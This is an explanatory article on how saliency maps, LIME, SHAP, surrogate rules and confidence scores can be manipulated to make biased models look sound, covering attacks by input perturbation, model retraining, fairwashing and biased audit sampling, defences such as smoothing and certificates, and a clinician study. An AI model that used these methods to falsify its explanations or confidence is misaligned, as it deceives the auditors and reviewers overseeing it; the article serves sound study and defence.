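# Manipulated AI explanations and confidence scores that induce misplaced trust

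## Explanations, confidence scores and the trust placed in them

An AI system that advises a person on a decision often shows an explanation and a confidence score beside its answer. A loan officer, for example, might see a recommendation to refuse an application, a list of the features that weighed most (low income, high existing debt, a short credit history) and the figure 90%, the model's reported probability of being right. The officer has to use these to judge whether to follow the recommendation. Experiments since 2017 have shown that people with the right access can alter both the list and the figure so that a biased or mistaken model looks sound.

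The officer is a reviewer, someone who decides whether to accept a model's output or whether an organisation may use the model at all. The provider is the organisation that owns or runs the model, and it usually supplies the explanations too. An auditor is an outsider who checks a whole model, for example for discrimination.

None of these people can easily check the recommendation against the facts. It takes years to learn whether an applicant will repay, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody ever finds out. Explanations and confidence scores serve as a substitute for that check, and in some places the law also requires lenders to give reasons. The usefulness of these explanations and scores depends on how a computer produces them.

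### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

The officer's list is a feature attribution: an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. When the input is an image, the features are pixels and the attribution takes the form of a heat map, or saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built theirs from a gradient. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score that a neural network computes for class $c$, say "pneumonia", on image $I$. Close to one particular image $I_0$ the score behaves roughly like a linear function of the pixels:

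$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. The map shows the absolute value of that rate at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the three colour channels if the image is in colour. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network.

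A bright pixel is thus one where a small change would move the score. The prediction can also depend on pixels that are not bright. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero, because the score has levelled off around the image being explained.

Gradients also require access to the inside of the model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only the model's answers. To explain one refused application, the program makes a large number of altered copies of it, with some features removed or changed at random. It runs the model on every copy and records the output. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the real application and fits a simple linear model to the recorded outputs. The coefficients of that linear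 model are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model being explained, $x$ is the real case and $z$ is an altered copy of it. $z'$ represents that copy with a one for each feature kept and a zero for each feature removed. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The penalty $\Omega$ rules out any linear model with more than a chosen number of features, because a list of several hundred would be too long for people to read.

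LIME's fit holds only near the case being explained. If the model is highly nonlinear even there, no linear summary will describe it well. Within those limits, LIME can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" and got 94% of the held-out messages right. The explanation for one message listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation gave good reason to reject a classifier that would have seemed trustworthy from its accuracy alone.

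*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and an average one. Suppose a model uses only income and race to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. Race is a sensitive feature, meaning an attribute on which the decision should not rest. The average estimate is 0.50 with neither feature known, 0.60 with only the applicant's income known, 0.70 with only race known, and 0.90 with both known, so there is 0.40 to divide. If income enters first, it adds 0.10 and race then adds 0.30. If race enters first, it adds 0.20 and income then adds 0.20. SHAP averages each feature's contributions over the two orders, giving income 0.15 and race 0.25.

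For a set $N$ of $d$ features, with $v(S)$ standing for the estimate when only the features in $S$ are known, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the features already in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order; with two features it is always one half. The shares add up to the whole difference, here 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, this is the only additive attribution that adds up to the whole difference, gives a missing feature nothing, and never gives a feature a smaller share in a model where it contributes more. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so most programs estimate the values from samples.

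The phrase "with only income known" poses a difficulty because most models cannot run with a feature missing. SHAP programs therefore keep the applicant's income, fill in race from a sample of other cases, and average the results. This sample is called the background data. According to *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022), the standard SHAP software draws 100 rows at random when the dataset it receives is larger than that.

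SHAP values depend on the choice of background data. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. With the same model, an applicant who earns 30,000 a year therefore gets a large attribution for income against people who average 60,000, and none against people who average 30,000. Sarpong and Commey show this dependence with a model that multiplies two inputs, each equal to 1. Against a reference case of (0, 0), each input receives half the credit, and against (1, 0), the second input receives all of it. Both results are correct for their reference case. SHAP values also depend on whether the program draws missing values freely or only from people who match the applicant on the known features. The two procedures agree only when the features are independent, which income and race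 in lending records may well not be.

The choice of attribution method also affects the explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An officer who sees one list of factors cannot tell from it that another respectable method would have ranked them differently.

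### Surrogate models and confidence scores

An auditor who must approve a whole model may receive a surrogate model instead of thousands of separate attributions. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one. For a bank's loan model, it could be a short list of rules that refuses applicants with income below one level and debt above another, and accepts the rest. A surrogate is usually judged by its fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same answer as the model it explains. If the rules and the bank's model agree on 930 of 1,000 past applications, fidelity is 93%.

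Fidelity measures whether an explanation gives the same answers as the model, not whether it uses the same reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify the assumption people make when they treat fidelity as evidence of shared reasoning, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption can fail. For example, a rule based on postcodes may reproduce the decisions of a model that uses race if race and postcode are correlated where the bank lends.

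A confidence score has a different origin. A typical neural classifier finishes its computation with one raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that sum to one,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the largest of them serves as the confidence in the corresponding answer. Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that answers with a score of 0.90 are right nine times in ten. Whether they are is a question of calibration, the agreement between reported confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Take 100 answers that a model gives at 90% confidence. A calibrated model would get about 90 of them right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level.

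To summarise such gaps in one number, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by their confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

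If another 100 answers are given at 60% confidence and 60 of them are right, the calibration error for these and the 100 overconfident answers together is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. If the 100 overconfident answers are instead mixed with 9,900 perfectly calibrated ones, the error drops to 0.002, although those 100 answers are no more reliable for the people they concern. Guo and colleagues also give a maximum calibration error, which is the error in the worst bin. Averages within a bin can mislead as well. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and is right for all of 50 applicants from one group and for 40 of 50 from another, the bin looks perfectly calibrated, but the score overstates the model's reliability for the second group.

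A model's confidence score can also change while its answer stays the same. Temperature scaling, the calibration method that Guo and colleagues found most effective, divides all the raw scores by a single number. With raw scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88%; dividing both by two lowers it to 73% without changing the answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the procedure does not affect a model's accuracy. The purpose here is honest, but the same property means that an accuracy test will not reveal whether anyone has tampered with the confidence scores.

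### Faithful, plausible and right

An officer looking at the list of reasons faces three separate questions: whether the list is true to the model, whether it sounds plausible, and whether the model is right about this applicant. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and "plausible" if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model is correct.

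The newsgroup classifier's explanation was useful because it was implausible and apparently faithful, while the model was right on most of the test messages. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about the opposite combination. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

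Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot tell whether an explanation is true to the model by looking at it more closely, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. People judge an explanation by its plausibility instead. Showing that people decide better with explanations than without does not prove that the explanations are true to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would be true to the model.

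Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, treat the model's answer, the human's answer and the truth as separate variables, and then ask whether the model's explanation matches the one the human would have given. In one of their examples, a model correctly refuses a loan but states the wrong reason, so the applicant corrects the wrong shortcoming. They also argue that a novice will accept almost any explanation, whereas an expert will notice a wrong output or explanation unless the case is ambiguous. That seems too hopeful about experts' ability to notice when an explanation misstates the model's reasons. An experienced loan officer knows what a good reason for refusal looks like, so a list of good reasons would look right even if the model had not used them.

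Misplaced trust is reliance on an output or a model that its actual reliability or conduct does not justify. It arises when a reviewer concludes from a plausible display that an unfaithful explanation is faithful or a wrong answer is right. Misplaced trust in reliability can be measured. An officer who treats answers as 90% reliable when 70% are right overestimates their reliability by 20 percentage points. Trust in a model's conduct can be misplaced even when its answer is right. In the SHAP example, race accounted for 0.25 of the estimate. If the officer's screen leaves race out, the officer will believe that it played no part, and that belief is wrong even if the applicant would have defaulted.

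Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) supply the vocabulary for this second case in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They treat trust as always concerning a particular contract, such as "predicts default correctly" or "does not discriminate by race", and a model can keep one contract while breaking another. They separate trust, an attitude of the person, from trustworthiness, the model's capacity to keep the contract. Trust that exceeds the model's trustworthiness leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. They count trust as warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, something other than trustworthiness was producing it, perhaps an attractive interface.

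Trust can be unwarranted without being misplaced. An officer who relies on a sound model because the screen looks professional has unwarranted trust, but this does no harm as long as the model stays sound. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise observes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. But the same officer would keep trusting the model if it got worse, which an attacker can exploit.

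### Who can alter what the reviewer sees

An explanation is the output of a procedure, so anyone who wants to change it must change what goes into the procedure or replace what comes out. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) represents an explanation as $g(f, x)$, where $g$ is the explanation method, $f$ the model and $x$ the case, and sorts attacks by which part the attacker changes. Four kinds of attacker matter for the cases that follow.

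An attacker who alters the input replaces $x$ with a slightly different $x'$, chosen to change the explanation while keeping the prediction about the same. The attacker must be able to change the file before the model processes it, but doesn't have to be inside the provider's organisation. Most methods also require the network's gradients to work out which small changes will have this effect, although Baniecki and Biecek list later ones that work without access to the model's internals.

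A provider who alters the model replaces $f$ and leaves the cases unchanged. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) designed a discriminatory classifier to look neutral to both methods. They assume a provider that owns the classifier, has a sample of realistic data, and must let customers and regulators query the model without seeing inside it. The provider doesn't need to control the explanation software, which an auditor may run independently. A contractor who trains the model can do the same, and sometimes so can someone who plants examples in the training data.

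A party who selects the audit data can manipulate the explanations without changing the model or the software. In the scenario of Laberge and colleagues, a company holds the model and the complete records. The auditor can query the model freely and receives its outputs for everyone, split by the sensitive feature. But for privacy reasons, the auditor gets full records for only a small subset of people, chosen by the company. To carry out the attack, the company needs only control over that choice and enough data and computing power to predict how it will affect the SHAP values.

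The remaining attacker controls what the reviewer reads, such as the rule summary in an audit file, the written rationale, or the confidence score beside the recommendation. Baniecki and Biecek call the version with substituted explanations "trust manipulation". The attacker must be able to edit a report or a screen. If the substitute has to match the model's answers with high fidelity, the attacker must also be able to run the model and compare. A bank that owns its model, keeps the records and designs the officer's screen has every kind of access described here, while an applicant controls only the application.

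## Small image changes that redraw a saliency map

An attacker who can edit an image before the model processes it can change the saliency map without changing the prediction. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) introduced this attack and uses a medical example. A model classifies a pathology slide as malignant, the map marks the part of the slide that most influenced the classification, and a doctor might choose that part for a biopsy. If an edited slide looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, but its map marks a different part, the doctor could take the biopsy from the wrong place.

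Their program searches for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class}$$

Here $I$ is the saliency map, $D$ measures how far two maps differ, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single pixel value may change. The program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase $D$, then moves all the pixels a small step in those directions. It repeats this 300 times and, among the resulting images that the network still labels as before, keeps the one whose map changed most. One variant lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A targeted variant concentrates the importance in a region the attacker chooses. In a photograph that the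 network correctly labelled "trailer truck", this variant moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck.

The main test used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly. They came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The team attacked simple gradient maps, integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on the two images. The attacks changed none of the predicted labels and hardly affected the model's confidence. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack.

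Random noise also reorders the exact pixel rankings, which complicates these results. In the control condition, the team moved every pixel value up or down by 8 at random (on the usual scale of 0 to 255), and fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, while the attacks visibly moved the highlighted area, which is the change a doctor would act on.

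Ghorbani and colleagues add that the saliency map is correct for both the original image and the altered copy, because a gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in one particular image. A reviewer goes wrong by taking the map to show which part of the slide matters in general.

### Matching a map of the attacker's choice

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what the whole map looks like. In one demonstration, they altered a photograph so that its saliency map contained the text "this explanation was manipulated". In another, an altered picture of a dog produced the saliency map of a cat.

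To find the altered image $\tilde x$, their program adjusts the pixels by gradient descent so as to minimise

$$\gamma\,\bigl\|g(\tilde x)-g(x)\bigr\|^2\;+\;\bigl\|h(\tilde x)-t\bigr\|^2$$

where $h$ is the map, $t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output. The part with $h$ shrinks as the map approaches the target, and the part with $g$ shrinks as the output returns to its original value. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. There is one technical obstacle. The networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero, and in such a network the gradient's own rate of change is zero almost everywhere, so the program cannot tell which way to move. Dombrowski and colleagues ran the search on a copy of the network with a rounded-off version of the unit, softplus, and then tested the finished image on the original network.

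They did this for 100 ImageNet images on the VGG-16 network with each of six explanation methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution. The last three pass the score backwards through the network under modified rules. Plots of structural similarity, correlation and mean squared error show that the altered map was close to its target and the altered image close to the original. Every image kept its classification, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001. Tests on three more networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121) and on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, gave comparable results.

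A reviewer watching the confidence score would therefore notice nothing. However, the attacker needs access to the inside of the network and, as *eXIAA* (2025) notes of the earlier attacks, must be able to work in several steps. Both teams measured only the maps, so their results don't show whether clinicians use heat maps at all.

### Why a tiny step can turn the gradient

Suppose a model with two features outputs the larger of them, $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$. At (0.501, 0.500), the output is 0.501 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the explanation assigns all the importance to the first feature. At (0.500, 0.501), the output is still 0.501, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each feature by 0.001 has moved all the importance to the second feature.

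A ReLU network behaves like this in many thousands of dimensions. Its score is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and the gradient is constant within each piece but jumps at the creases. The large number of pixels also helps the attacker. Ghorbani and colleagues show for a very simple model that, if every pixel moves by the same tiny amount in the worst direction, the relative change in the importance scores grows with the number of pixels. Consistent with this, they found that the small CIFAR-10 pictures were more resistant than the ImageNet photographs. They also found that the direction that changes the map fastest can be perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest, which explains how an attack can change the map without changing the prediction.

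Dombrowski and colleagues turned the idea of a crease into a bound. All the images that get the same output form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way. For two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

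The map can change by at most the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, $|\lambda_{\max}|$, times the distance between the images along the surface, $d_g$. Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus units, which approach ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The proof covers only gradient maps in regions where the gradient does not shrink to zero.

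In the example, the contour for 0.501 is a right-angled corner. The path along it between the two points is 0.002 long, and the unit gradient changes by $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, over that distance. A smooth surface would need a curvature of at least 700 to match this. Low curvature therefore guarantees a stable map, while high curvature makes an unstable one possible but not certain. The experiments show that attackers can find such instability.

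### Changing the weights and leaving the image alone

A provider can falsify a saliency map by retraining the model, leaving the images unchanged. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) briefly fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on any map that differed from the one they wanted. One penalty pushed the highlighted area to the edges of the image, whatever the image showed. Another swapped the maps of two classes, African elephants and fire engines.

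The change carried over to images the networks had never seen. The team checked 10,000 of them with Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. By their own threshold for success, the frame attack worked on 89% of images with VGG19, 97% with ResNet50 and 82% with DenseNet121. Accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.5% for VGG19, from 76.1% to 74.2% for ResNet50 and from 74.4% to 73.7% for DenseNet121. The swap was less reliable. With Grad-CAM on ResNet50, it succeeded on 76% of composite test pictures for elephants and 88% for fire engines, but on DenseNet121 it almost always failed.

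Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed the model's reasoning, in which case the new map might be accurate. Using one of their altered networks, they disturbed pixels in order of importance and measured how much the predictions worsened. When they followed the original map, predictions worsened almost equally in the original and altered networks, so both still relied on the same pixels. When they followed the new map, predictions worsened less than when pixels were disturbed in random order, so the new map misrepresented what the model relied on. The same method hid discrimination in a model that predicts income from census data. The model's original explanation gave high importance to race and sex. After the extra training, both had almost disappeared from the explanation, while accuracy stayed essentially the same.

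*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why such a model always exists. (Fairwashing means using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair.) Real data fill only a thin slice of all possible inputs. Training determines the model's behavior within that slice, but a gradient also depends on the model's behavior just outside it, which the provider is free to choose.

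In one example, a bank's model scores applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax equals zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. But this changes the gradient from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), so the explanation now points to income and tax even though gender still determines the score almost entirely.

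Nobody can write down the slice exactly for image networks, so Anders and colleagues approximated the trick by training. They altered networks that classify small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects so that their saliency maps showed the number 42. The maps' structural similarity to that target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network produced misleading maps under three gradient-based methods.

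Testing the bank's model on past applicants would reveal nothing. An auditor who could submit made-up applications with impossible values, such as tax at half of income, would see erratic scores. LIME and SHAP routinely submit unrealistic cases, but this gives a provider a different way to deceive the auditor.

Some maps have a more basic defect. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained it on random labels, to see whether the maps changed. According to Heo and colleagues, some popular maps stayed much the same, which suggests that they do not depend on what the model has learned. A map that never changes may therefore only mean that the method ignores the model. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) left guided backpropagation out of their tests in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* because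 they were concerned about this insensitivity. Grad-CAM passed the check, but Heo and colleagues still fooled it, so a map that responds to random weights can still be open to deliberate manipulation.

### Smoothing the network and averaging over noise

The curvature bound suggests making $\beta$ small as a defence. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the original network for the prediction but compute the map from a copy with softplus units and a $\beta$ of about one. In the two-feature example, the maximum equals $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Replacing ReLU with softplus at $\beta=1$ removes the jump in the gradient, which is now (0.50025, 0.49975) at the first point and (0.49975, 0.50025) at the second. On altered images, this smoothing restored the original map, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed map did markedly worse. Computing the smoothed map takes no more computation than an ordinary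 gradient map.

After smoothing, the map describes a different function from the real model. At (0.7, 0.5) the real model responds only to the first feature, but the smoothed copy divides the credit 55 to 45 and outputs about 1.3 instead of 0.7. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, swapped softplus units into an already trained ResNet50 and used the altered network for predictions as well as maps. The maps became perfectly stable, but accuracy on a ten-class task dropped from 77% to 10%, the level of random guessing. If a provider uses the smoothed network only for the map, the predictions are unaffected, but the map may come from a network that can no longer classify.

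SmoothGrad avoids altering the units. It adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this 10 to 50 times and averages the results. Wang and colleagues proved that the average is exactly the gradient map of a blurred version of the model, and that

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;\frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|x-x'\|$$

where $F$ is the largest output the model can give and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. Doubling the noise divides the bound by four. It also blurs the model more, so here too the reviewer gets stability in exchange for a less exact account of the model. Wang and colleagues caution that an attacker may still find a neighbouring image where the surface is so different that the chosen noise cannot even it out.

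Averaging also makes the provider's attack reduce the model's accuracy more. Heo and colleagues had to sacrifice around 10% of VGG19's top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses) to produce a convincing false SmoothGrad map, compared with about 1% for the other maps. An accuracy test could detect a loss of that size.

To counter the altered weights, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the slice of real data. In the bank example, this gives roughly (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both the original and the manipulated model, so gender again ranks highest. The slice is hard to find. Estimating it for CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and the team described the task for ImageNet as challenging and computationally demanding.

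### Training a network to have stable maps

Besides smoothing the map after the fact, a provider can train the network itself to be smoother, for example by adding a penalty on curvature to the training objective, as Wang and colleagues did. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, found that low curvature is not enough if people look only at the highest-scoring features, because even a slight change swaps features with nearly equal scores. In one of their images, an altered map that was closer to the original by the usual distance measure kept 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while a more distant one kept 92%. Their method therefore also widens the gap between the highest-scoring features and the rest. It takes less computing time than adversarial training, which constructs a new attack on every training image and so multiplies the computing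 time by the number of steps in that attack.

In May 2026 Mehrpanah and colleagues compared the main remedies under the same attack. They trained two networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet: ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. The second is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses attention weights to decide how to combine them. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in the direction of the gradient map that the attack could cause, minus a penalty for any change in the output. Zero means no change, and the maximum is about 2.

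| Remedy | ResNet50: accuracy / sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy / sensitivity | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% / 0.61 | 67% / 0.11 | – |
| Softplus units from the start | 75% / 0.10 | 63% / 0.07 | none |
| Softplus units after training | 10% / 0.00 | 59% / 0.06 | none |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% / 0.11 | 74% / 0.08 | about 4 times as slow |
| Adversarial training | 78% / 0.21 | 68% / 0.08 | a second forward and backward pass |
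| Sharpness-aware training | 79% / 0.30 | 66% / 0.10 | a second forward and backward pass |
| Higher learning rate | 83% / 0.10 | 73% / 0.07 | none |

A sensitivity of 0.61 means that the attack could turn the average ResNet50 map by at least 35 degrees, and 0.10 corresponds to about 6 degrees. Raising the learning rate was the least demanding remedy and worked as well as almost any other. Training then takes larger steps and cannot settle in sharply curved regions. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove under idealised conditions that a higher learning rate also lowers the curvature that matters for the maps. The transformer's gradient maps improved little because they were already fairly stable.

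Transformers, however, are often explained by showing their attention weights. The gains often failed to carry over to these explanations, and a higher learning rate could make them easier to manipulate. The weights in each layer must add up to one, so if a network has learned to concentrate them on a few patches, an attack can shift them to others. Higher learning rates produce more concentrated attention. Dropping the requirement that the weights add up to one solved the problem in the experiments, but it has the serious drawback that the provider cannot reuse an already trained transformer. A hospital that buys a finished model cannot make any of these changes.

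*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that a very stable saliency map can still highlight a misleading region. Adversarial training may even make such a map more persuasive, because robust models often have visually sharper and sparser gradients, as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) points out.

### Certificates for single pixels

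Passing a test against known attacks does not rule out a better attack. A certificate does, for all changes up to a stated size. Earlier certificates gave one number for the whole image, such as the least possible overlap between the top pixels before and after an attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They add noise to the image 100 times, compute a map each time, and record whether a given pixel falls in the top K percent. If it does so with a probability above 75%, the pixel counts as certified important. If it falls outside with a probability above 75%, it counts as certified unimportant, and otherwise the method abstains. The guarantee holds, with 99.9% confidence, for every change to the image of total length below

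$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Anani and colleagues tested twelve explanation methods on five ImageNet models. The share of certified pixels was close to zero for the maps that began this line of research, those computed at the pixel level with simple gradients, integrated gradients and two related methods. LRP did much better, and RISE did best. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, so it already averages over many disturbed copies. The simple gradient scored very well when computed at the network's last spatial layer, but only because it produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. In a test with four pictures side by side, these maps located the right picture no better than chance.

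The certified radius is also small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over the image moves each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. The random noise in the 2017 experiment moved every value by 8 levels, a length of about 12. More noise allows a larger radius, but for most methods fewer pixels then pass.

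Both Anani and colleagues and Mehrpanah and colleagues deal only with changes to the image. A certificate applies to the network in its current form, so if a provider has already retrained the network to make its saliency maps highlight the frame of every picture, the frame may well be certified as important. Heo and colleagues saw no way for a regulator to detect such a change without the original model or the training data, which system owners typically do not disclose.

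## Clinicians who followed a biased model although heat maps showed its fault

An attacker gains from forging a saliency map only if an honest one would have alerted the reviewer. A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested whether honest maps do this, in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The team showed hospital clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, gave about half of the clinicians heat maps on which the bias was visible, and counted the correct diagnoses.

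### Three models with a built-in fault

The patients had acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could not get enough oxygen into the blood. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have several of these or none. According to The Hospitalist, physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took the online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician read nine vignettes (case descriptions with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray) and assessed each patient for all three diseases. The first two vignettes had no AI input and set the baseline. The next six included AI predictions, and in the last one a hypothetical colleague gave advice.

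The model scored each disease from 0 to 100. A heat map appeared only if the score was 50 or higher, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*.

Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biased versions. One always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when a particular image filter had been applied to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the standard model produced the scores for the other two diseases.

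According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team built the pneumonia version by training a model to predict age and presenting its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. The heat map therefore accurately marked what the model used. On one published X-ray, it highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, whose density reveals a person's age. Pneumonia affects the lungs, and this patient didn't have it, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Michael Sjoding, one of the senior researchers, said in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heart-failure maps highlighted body fat.

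These explanations were faithful and implausible, like the list of irrelevant words that exposed the newsgroup classifier. They should have been easy to use.

### What the heat maps changed

Accuracy here is the share of all assessments that were correct. The figures come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Model | Heat maps | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
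|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.0% | – |
| Standard | no | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard | yes | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased | no | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased | yes | 63.9% | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Healthcare Dive reports a difference of 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. With the standard model, the maps had added 1.5 points. If clinicians had used the maps to decide when to disregard the model, the gain should have been far larger where the model was wrong, but it was about the same size.

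A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small benefit from the heat maps, but the treatment decisions give less reason to expect one. Live Science reports that clinicians chose the correct treatment 70.3% of the time on their own and 55.1% of the time with a biased model, whether or not they saw heat maps.

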